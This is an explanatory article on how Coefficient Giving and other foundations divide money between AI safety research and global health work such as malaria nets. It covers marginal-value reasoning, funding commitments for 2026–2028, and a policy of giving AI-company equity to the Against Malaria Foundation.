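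A defender of the shares can answer that the $2,000 is a guess about how much risk the research removes. If the true figure is $20,000, the $6 million would save only 300 lives through AI safety and the move would do harm. But if $2,000 and $20,000 are equally likely, the move saves 1,650 lives on average, still more than the 1,000 lost. The defence is stronger if the staff suspect that rough estimates of benefit are usually too high, or if the causes serve values that the staff cannot compare, in which case nobody knows that moving the money is a gain.

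The shares can also change over time. If the AI safety team lacks good projects this year, it can lend $20 million to the malaria team and get the money back when it has more to fund, which leaves both teams better off by their own standards. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend on how likely the worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and what people with different worldviews might fairly agree to.

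### How Coefficient Giving divides its budget

Berger writes in the letter that Coefficient has tried to equalise the value of the last dollar it spends "within and sometimes across cause areas", and that some choices between worldviews remain zero-sum. It has come close within health, where GiveWell reports that Coefficient now applies about the same funding threshold to GiveWell's recommendations as to its other global health work. Setting a common threshold for bed nets and AI safety would require making the disputed judgements about risk and future people.

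Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025. Manifund counted $409 million for AI safety that year, about two-fifths as much. The table lists Coefficient's largest later commitments, which are only part of its budget because it also funds other causes, such as farm animal welfare.

| Purpose | Commitment | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks, including AI | $1 billion | 2026 |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $1 billion | 2026 |
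| GiveWell's core grantmaking | $1.5 billion | 2027 |
| GiveWell's expanded malaria grantmaking | $2 billion | 2027 and 2028 |

On these figures, health and catastrophic risks get equal amounts in 2026, but actual spending is slower. By the end of November, Coefficient had funded $373.4 million in grants that GiveWell recommended that year.

Most of GiveWell's share pays to deliver existing products. Coefficient's fund for science and global health research has averaged about $55 million a year in grants since 2016. In 2025, Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field, up from $168 million in 2024. The research fund expanded in 2023, so its yearly average may understate its current spending, but Coefficient still favours AI safety over neglected disease research by much more than its overall split between AI and health suggests.

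Berger gives separate reasons for the growth on each side. On AI safety, he writes that better AI models made experiments more productive, so money and talented people became the main limits. He once doubted that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but has been struck by how much more accurate the people who expected rapid AI progress have been.

In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) says this health funding increased mainly because Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz want to spend faster. Coefficient expects other donors to arrive soon and wants to save lives while doing so is still cheap. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions. Reid chose malaria because it kills so many people and cheap tools can prevent and treat it, yet more people died of it in 2024 than in 2015.

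So much money will change the benchmark, which is the cost of saving a life. According to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, the marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years. At $15,000, $1 billion spent on AI safety would match bed nets if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.0008 percentage points, a third of the earlier threshold.

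Some supporters of AI safety would have divided the money differently. Dalva, on an Effective Altruism Forum thread, called the larger commitment to GiveWell a bad decision under a wide range of beliefs about AI and biosecurity, but was much less opposed if the money did not come at the expense of those causes. It may not in the short run, because Coefficient has said that a shortage of grantmakers limits its AI giving. Charities that distribute nets can absorb large sums more easily. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant, $212 million towards nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. There is still some trade-off, because Coefficient could save the money for AI safety later.

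### Why a malaria charity gets shares in AI companies

In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it would give any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains why. Coefficient wants to invest in for-profit companies that do important safety work, but it also funds work on AI policy. If it owned part of a company that tests AI models, for example, a law requiring such tests would make its shares more valuable, and critics could question its motives for backing the law.

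Giving the shares away immediately leaves neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures with a stake, but the charity will get no cash for some time. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the equity will be worth. The gifts add to malaria funding if the companies succeed, but Coefficient adopted the policy to protect its independence, so the policy is weak evidence about whether nets do more good than AI safety.

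The policy leaves some links to the industry in place. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their own stake in Anthropic, later worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said this would dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They plan to use any significant return for philanthropy, so the amount they can give away still depends partly on Anthropic's success.

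### The OpenAI Foundation and the Gates Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation also supports both health and AI safety. Manifund lists the foundation's priority programmes as life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience (which includes AI safety), and civil society and philanthropy. Because the foundation's health work began with Alzheimer's disease, its choices are weak evidence of how it would compare a malaria drug with AI safety research. It also has a large stake in OpenAI, the kind of interest that Coefficient avoids under its equity policy.

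The Gates Foundation concentrates on global health and poverty, and is not among the 13 AI safety funders on Manifund's list. It treats AI mostly as a tool for its existing work. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that the foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's model Claude to screen vaccine candidates and help health workers and farmers, particularly in poorer countries.

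This concentration can be reasonable even for someone who wants the world to fund both causes. The allocation rule applies to total spending, so one foundation can specialise in health while another funds AI safety. Specialising also lets a foundation use the same scientific staff for many grants. Specialising is a mistake by the foundation's own standards if its last health grant does less good than it thinks the money would do elsewhere.

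### How much weight the funders' choices deserve

Coefficient's commitments suggest that its staff and donors find both causes plausible and do not want to put all their money into one. They also think philanthropy can fill gaps in both. Tuna told Stanford PACS that philanthropists are freer than governments or businesses to take risks, and gave diseases of the world's poorest people as an example. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger similarly argues that governments move too slowly on AI and that companies should not regulate themselves.

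These judgements come from people who have studied many proposals, but the split also reflects the donors' wishes, the number of grantmakers and Coefficient's origins at GiveWell. Nobody has measured how much AI safety grants reduce the risk of catastrophe, so Coefficient cannot check whether it chose the right proportions.

Agreement between funders is weaker evidence when their money comes from the same sources. Moskovitz's money supports several of the AI safety funds, and The Next Web points out that much of the new money comes from a few AI companies. People who made their fortunes in AI may understand its dangers unusually well, or they may overrate its importance.

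Coefficient's split would be the wrong model for a small donor even if it were perfect for Coefficient. A donor with $10,000 who copied its equal commitments for 2026 would give $5,000 to each cause. If the next dollar does three times as much good in one cause as in the other, that donor achieves a third less than by giving the whole $10,000 to the better one.
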